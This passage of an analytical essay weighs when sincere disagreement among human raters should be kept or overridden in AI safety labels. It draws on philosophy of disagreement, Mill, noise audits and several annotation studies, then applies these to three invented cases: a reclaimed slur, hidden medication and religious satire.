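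Thomas Kelly objects in "The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement" (2005) that the quality of people's reasoning matters, as well as their number and general competence. If one person has assessed the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first has less reason to change their view. A rater who noticed that the father keeps spitting the tablets out may have a better reason than seven raters who thought the question was about crushing pills. Ralph Wedgwood, in "The Moral Evil Demons" (2010), argues that it can be rational to trust one's own moral intuitions more than other people's.

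Philosophers also disagree about the equal weight view itself, so people who hold it seem to have a reason to give it up. Elga answers in "How to Disagree about How to Disagree" (2010) that any consistent rule for handling disagreement has to exempt itself, though not everyone finds this convincing. For labels, Kelly's objection matters most in practice, because a developer who wants to know which side reasoned better needs to read the raters' reasons, and a count of models doesn't include them.

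### Mill and the minorities who were wrong

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defense of minority opinion in *On Liberty* (1859). A minority view may be true, and people who suppress it are assuming they can't be wrong. It may be partly true and supply something the common view leaves out. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it end up holding their own view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Mill thought our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

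Relabeling can keep the three raters' objection from reaching later models in the chain, so that within the chain the judgment is no longer open to challenge in the way Mill wanted. It doesn't silence the raters in Mill's sense, since they are still free to say what they think.

The reply to Mill is that many minority moral views have been wrong. People remember the early opponents of slavery because they turned out to be right, and forget most of the eccentrics of the same period. A rater who labels an answer "harmful" because it treats a mixed-race couple as normal may repeat the label at every retest, give a reason and belong to a group with the same pattern of judgments. The label would still be wrong, even though it would pass every test for considered dissent described so far.

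Mill can accept this, because his argument doesn't depend on minorities usually being right. He thought serious controversy normally ends on one question after another as people make progress. He considered this beneficial when the opinions were true and dangerous when they were false, and he wanted teachers to keep presenting the strongest objections to settled views so that people would still understand those views. A developer could similarly keep an objection and its answer on file, even after deciding that the objection fails.

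The number of people on each side is little help in deciding whether a moral judgment is right. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. A labeling chain that removed the minority view would have removed the right view if it started from the 1958 answers and the wrong one if it started from the 2021 answers.

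## When is one uniform label justified although the dissent is sincere?

A retest and a request for reasons can show that a rater really objects to hiding tablets in a father's food, but not whether a safety classifier should be trained to reflect that objection. The chatbot has to answer the son one way or another, and a company may have good grounds for a single rule that some thoughtful people reject.

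### Applying a policy or recording a view

A sincere label can be an error if the rater answered a different question from the one the developer asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labeling, in which raters apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, from descriptive labeling, in which raters report their own beliefs and the dataset works like a detailed survey.

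Suppose a policy permits advice on crushing tablets to give to someone secretly, as long as the answer refers the user to a pharmacist. A rater may think the deception is wrong and still see that the policy permits such an answer. If she labels it "harmful" anyway, her label is an error in a dataset that applies the policy, even if she applies it consistently. In a dataset that records raters' views, the same label is correct because it reports what she thinks.

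Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the last column, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
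| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The 73.9 percent agreement rate is not far above chance, because the figures imply that raters in that group called only about a fifth of the posts hateful. Two people labeling at random at that rate would agree about 67 percent of the time. Asking about "criteria" made no difference without detailed guidelines. Raters with only a short definition tended to split on the same posts as those giving personal opinions, so people seem to fall back on their own views when the rules don't settle a case.

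The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can get people to apply a rule consistently, but raters could agree just as well on a bad rule. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the rule down, because people can then review and challenge it. They can do that only if they can read it, and Facebook's 300-page moderation guidelines, for example, became public in 2021 through a whistleblower. The people who write the guidelines can also leave out minority beliefs before any rater sees an item.

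According to Röttger and colleagues, most language datasets are designed neither to survey people's beliefs nor to apply a single one, because their creators don't address raters' subjectivity. If a relabeling chain starts from such a dataset and converges, its final labels look like the result of a policy, although nobody wrote or approved one.

### The case for treating like cases alike

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument for uniform judgments in their book *Noise* (2021). If one judge would give a defendant a month in prison and another would give a year for the same crime, the sentence depends on which judge hears the case. That is unfair to the defendant even if the average sentence is right.

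The book recommends a "noise audit", in which people who do the same job judge the same cases separately. Kahneman described one at an insurance company in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Executives expected the underwriters' figures to vary by about 10 percent, but they varied by about 55 percent. Nobody needs to know the correct figure to run the audit, because variation shows that some underwriters are wrong.

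Noise adds to error in the same way as bias, which is the average error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Relabeling with a model can remove the noise in human scores but add enough bias to cancel the benefit. Suppose a correctly applied policy would give the tablets answer a harm score of 40 out of 100. Human scores average 42, with a standard deviation of 14, so their mean squared error is 4 + 196 = 200. A model that always gives 45 has an error of only 25, but one that always gives 55 has an error of 225, which is slightly worse than the human scores despite its perfect consistency.

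Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds. The table's examples from other professions come from *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business.

| Kind of noise | In other professions | In safety labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Some judges punish bank robbers more severely than others on average | One rater says "harmful" more often than the rest |
| Pattern noise | Underwriters recommend different prices for a specific policy | One rater objects when an answer helps deceive a patient |
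| Occasion noise | A radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days | A rater says "harmful" on Monday and "acceptable" on Friday |

Few people would defend occasion noise. Pattern noise is harder to dismiss, because it includes the judgments of a rater with a considered objection to hidden medicine. Harvard Law School's description of *Noise* defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", but the raters in the tablets case disagree about whether their judgments should be identical. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to performance and the rest is noise. By that measure, a manager who gives a high score because she values patience with junior staff adds noise if her colleagues don't value it, although she may have noticed something they should care about.

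Kahneman told Nesterak that he and his co-authors define noise as "unwanted variability" and are mainly concerned with organizations that want to speak with one voice. He didn't want film reviewers, or team members with different expertise, to all agree. So the argument for reducing noise applies after an organization has decided that it wants one voice on a question, and doesn't settle whether it should.

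A noise audit of medical labels shows how much the category of pattern noise can hide. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Level noise, meaning differences in how strict they were overall, accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in the labels. The criterion being applied accounted for 15.8 percent, and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent to pattern and occasion noise.

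That remainder seems to overstate the noise, because it also includes real differences between good and bad answers that physicians agree about. Judging by how often two physicians disagreed on the same case, pattern and occasion noise together make up a little under 60 percent of the variance. The data can't separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice.

Even when an organization wants one voice, the fairness argument supports uniform decisions more directly than uniform labels. Defendants get different sentences because they face different judges, but everyone who uses a chatbot may face the same classifier. If that classifier gives the tablets answer a 30 percent probability of being harmful and blocks only answers above 50 percent, it won't block the answer for any son. The developer can treat them all alike without deleting the three objections.

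Noisy labels can cause unequal treatment. If a strict rater labeled most of the questions about dementia and a lenient one labeled most of the questions about children, the classifier may learn to treat the two topics differently only because different people labeled them. Correcting for each rater's overall strictness would help.

Consistency can also be unfair when it ignores a relevant difference. Sanskrit has two terms for justice that Munir and colleagues contrast. *Niti* means pursuing fairness through standard rules, and *nyaya* means removing injustice in people's actual lives. Munir and colleagues think labeling practice strongly favors *niti*. A rule that gives every answer about crushing tablets the same label is consistent, but it treats a father who agreed to the crushing like one who keeps spitting the tablets out.

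### Experts who disagree on principle

A developer might ask experts to settle contested items. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this approach in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and practicing, then scored 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, using a five-point scale.

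The psychiatrists still agreed poorly on every quality. The study's main measure, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A common minimum for acceptable reliability is 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts, where the average deviation was about 0.60 points, than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where it was 0.46.

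The experts agreed least on "boundaries", or how clearly an answer conveyed the chatbot's limits. Expert C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4. In interviews afterwards, Expert C said they gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

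In a noise audit, Expert C's low scores would look mostly like level noise, and the usual advice would be to recalibrate the expert. But the interviews suggest that the scores follow a principle, so differences classed as level noise can reflect values, just as pattern noise can. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which represents neither expert's standard. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice about "who bears the clinical risk".

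They also doubt that further discussion would resolve such disagreements, because one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. That may be too pessimistic about labeling. The developer could write a rule that requires an explicit reminder in every answer, or one that accepts a referral, and both experts could apply it whether or not they agreed with it. The disagreement about values would then be about which rule to write, and people could see it and argue about it.

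The study is also small. Each of the three clinical outlooks it describes belongs to one person. All three experts trained in the United States, and nobody rated the same answer twice. The interviews came after the ratings, so the experts may have made their scores sound more principled than they were. The paper is inconsistent about Expert C's scores for harm, which averaged more than 4.7. Jafari and colleagues interpret them to mean that Expert C saw great potential for harm, which would fit the low scores elsewhere. But they also say that 5 is the best score on every scale, in which case Expert C thought the answers were almost harmless.

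Their recommendations don't depend on this detail. They suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before they start scoring, so that each score comes with the standard behind it, and that developers have people review the items with the widest disagreement.

### What minority labels add and what they cost

Minority labels can record harms that most raters overlook. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, studied two datasets of posts labeled for sexism. In one, three raters per post chose among 11 kinds of sexism. Pandya and colleagues compared the majority's label with the label that the fewest raters chose. Five less obvious categories, such as backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 26 percent of the minority labels, 11 percent of the majority labels and 12 percent of an expert's labels.

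They also took 100 disputed posts from each dataset and asked an expert whether the minority label was a valid opinion or noise. The expert found 69 percent valid in one dataset and 76 percent in the other. These figures may be too high, because a label counted as valid if someone could justify it, and that can include labels the original raters would withdraw. In the dataset with 11 categories, most of the valid disagreements came from posts that fitted more than one category. A post can contain a slur and also dehumanize women, but raters could choose only one label. Letting them choose several would keep that information without any debate about values.

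Using the minority label as the final answer also has drawbacks. When Pandya and colleagues trained a model on the minority labels for the other dataset, it labeled 49 percent of posts sexist, although only 34 percent had that label in the data. The same model trained on majority labels flagged 28 percent. The extra flags would affect the people who wrote the posts. Pandya and colleagues think the choice should depend on the use, and that a livestream that tolerates no sexism may reasonably flag more than a large social network.

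### Is variation valuable in itself?

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) make the strongest claim for preserving disagreement in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. They think researchers should value variation in human labels as an expression of the plurality of human values, and not only as a signal that can improve a model.

If variation in labels is only a useful signal, a developer can drop it once a benchmark shows that keeping it doesn't improve the model, but if it is an end in itself, the developer still needs a reason to drop it. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples, and fewer than 25 percent of those disagreements were pure error.

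However, one of their own examples makes the claim hard to accept for all variation. Two raters preferred different answers to a request for blue cocktail recipes, apparently because one answer began with a chatty introduction and the other went straight to the recipes. It is hard to see why anyone should preserve that difference for its own sake. The stronger argument for preserving disagreement is that people deserve a say in systems that affect them, but this applies to the tablets and hardly to the cocktails.

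Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require a single decision, and they compare these situations to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions. A dataset could do the same by storing the label that the classifier will enforce together with every rater's label and reasons. Kahneman's defendants would be treated consistently, and a later policy team could still read the dissenting raters' reasons.

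### Keeping a dissent without obeying it

If developers keep every sincere dissent, they will also keep prejudice, since a prejudiced rater can give the same label on a retest and explain it. Suppose a chatbot gives a woman who wears a headscarf ordinary advice about a job interview, and one rater in twenty labels it "harmful" because he thinks women like her shouldn't have such jobs. A model that reproduces the label distribution would call such answers harmful one time in twenty.

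This objection still stands if variation is treated as an end in itself, because Xu and colleagues define human label variation as legitimate disagreement, and someone has to decide which disagreements are legitimate. For a safety classifier, the developer has to make that moral judgment and defend it.

A majority vote only appears to avoid that judgment. It would remove the label about the headscarf if one rater in twenty held this view, but enforce it if eleven did. A written rule that a person's religion is never a reason to call advice harmful would exclude the label in both cases, and the raters it overrules could see why.

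Careless labels are easier to deal with, because nobody has a claim to have their mistakes preserved. But a team can check only a sample of labels. It can easily keep the unchecked ones in the raw record without training a model to reproduce them. If a later check shows that objections to hidden medicine are mostly considered judgments, the team can go back to that record, which it couldn't do if it had overwritten the labels.

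### Three cases

The arguments so far favor enforcing one label when a rule that people can read settles the case and those people need equal treatment. The arguments are weaker when no rule settles the case, or when the raters who chose the label will never be affected by it. The three cases below are invented.

A gay man posts a photo of himself with friends and describes the group with a slur that they have reclaimed. The platform's policy bans slurs as attacks but lets people use them about themselves. Three of the ten raters notice that he is in the photo and label the post "acceptable". The other seven misread the slur as an attack and label it "harmful".

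The minority's label is justified as the uniform label here. Most of the seven have misread the post, much as some raters in Pandya and colleagues' data misread sarcasm or missed that a writer was quoting someone to disagree. Perhaps one of them understood the post but thinks nobody should ever use the word. Her label is sincere but still an error under this policy, and the platform should keep it as an argument for changing the rule.

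Wrongly removing the post harms its author and others who learn not to talk that way in public, while wrongly allowing a real attack harms the people the slur targets. Both mistakes mainly harm gay people, which is a good reason to have gay raters check these labels, as Fleisig and colleagues' argument about targeted groups suggests.

**A medical answer under a written policy.** Under the chatbot maker's policy, an answer about altering a medicine is acceptable if it warns that some tablets are unsafe to crush and refers the user to a pharmacist. The tablets answer does both, so the correct label under the policy is "acceptable", and the three objectors departed from the policy. A uniform label is reasonable because two sons with the same question should get the same information.

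But the rule doesn't mention secrecy. If the objectors think it should, their labels point to a gap in the policy, and the team should decide whether to close it. Written criteria don't prevent this kind of disagreement, as the HealthBench physicians showed. In that dataset, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, but a team can fix it, for example by adding to the item whether the father's doctor has agreed to hiding the medicine.

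Either mistake would mostly harm the father. If the label is wrongly "acceptable", his son may deceive him against his will. If it is wrongly "harmful", the chatbot may refuse to help, and the father may go without his medicine or get a crushed tablet that should have been left whole. He isn't the user and can't complain to the company. The three objectors may be the only people in the process considering his point of view, so the company should send their reasons to whoever writes the policy, even if the label doesn't change.

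A user asks for a comic sketch in which a god runs a complaints office and keeps losing the prayers. Some raters find this an insult to something sacred, while others consider it ordinary satire. They all understand the joke, and the policy prohibits attacks on believers but doesn't mention jokes about gods.

There is little direct evidence about how raters judge such cases. Munir and colleagues remark that Western norms can overlook religious sensitivities, which is a reason to distrust a label from a mostly Western panel but doesn't show what the label should be. This is the weakest of the three cases for a uniform label. The chatbot still has to write the sketch or decline, so the company has to decide, but it could reasonably decide differently for a comedy-writing tool and a primary-school assistant. The training data should keep the raters' disagreement so that a later model can serve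 both products.

If the company wrongly calls the sketch harmful, the mistake hurts comedians and critics of the religion, including people who have left it and use humor to talk about that. If it wrongly calls the sketch acceptable, the mistake hurts believers, especially where they are a small group that already faces hostility. Under a majority vote, the risk to each group depends on who happened to be on the panel.

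Consistency across religions still matters. If raters object mainly to jokes about their own faith, a vote will protect the religions that are well represented on the panel and leave the others open to mockery. The company can test for this by changing only the religion in the sketch and checking whether the label changes. Either allowing or refusing such sketches may be right, but the company would need a good reason to treat religions differently.
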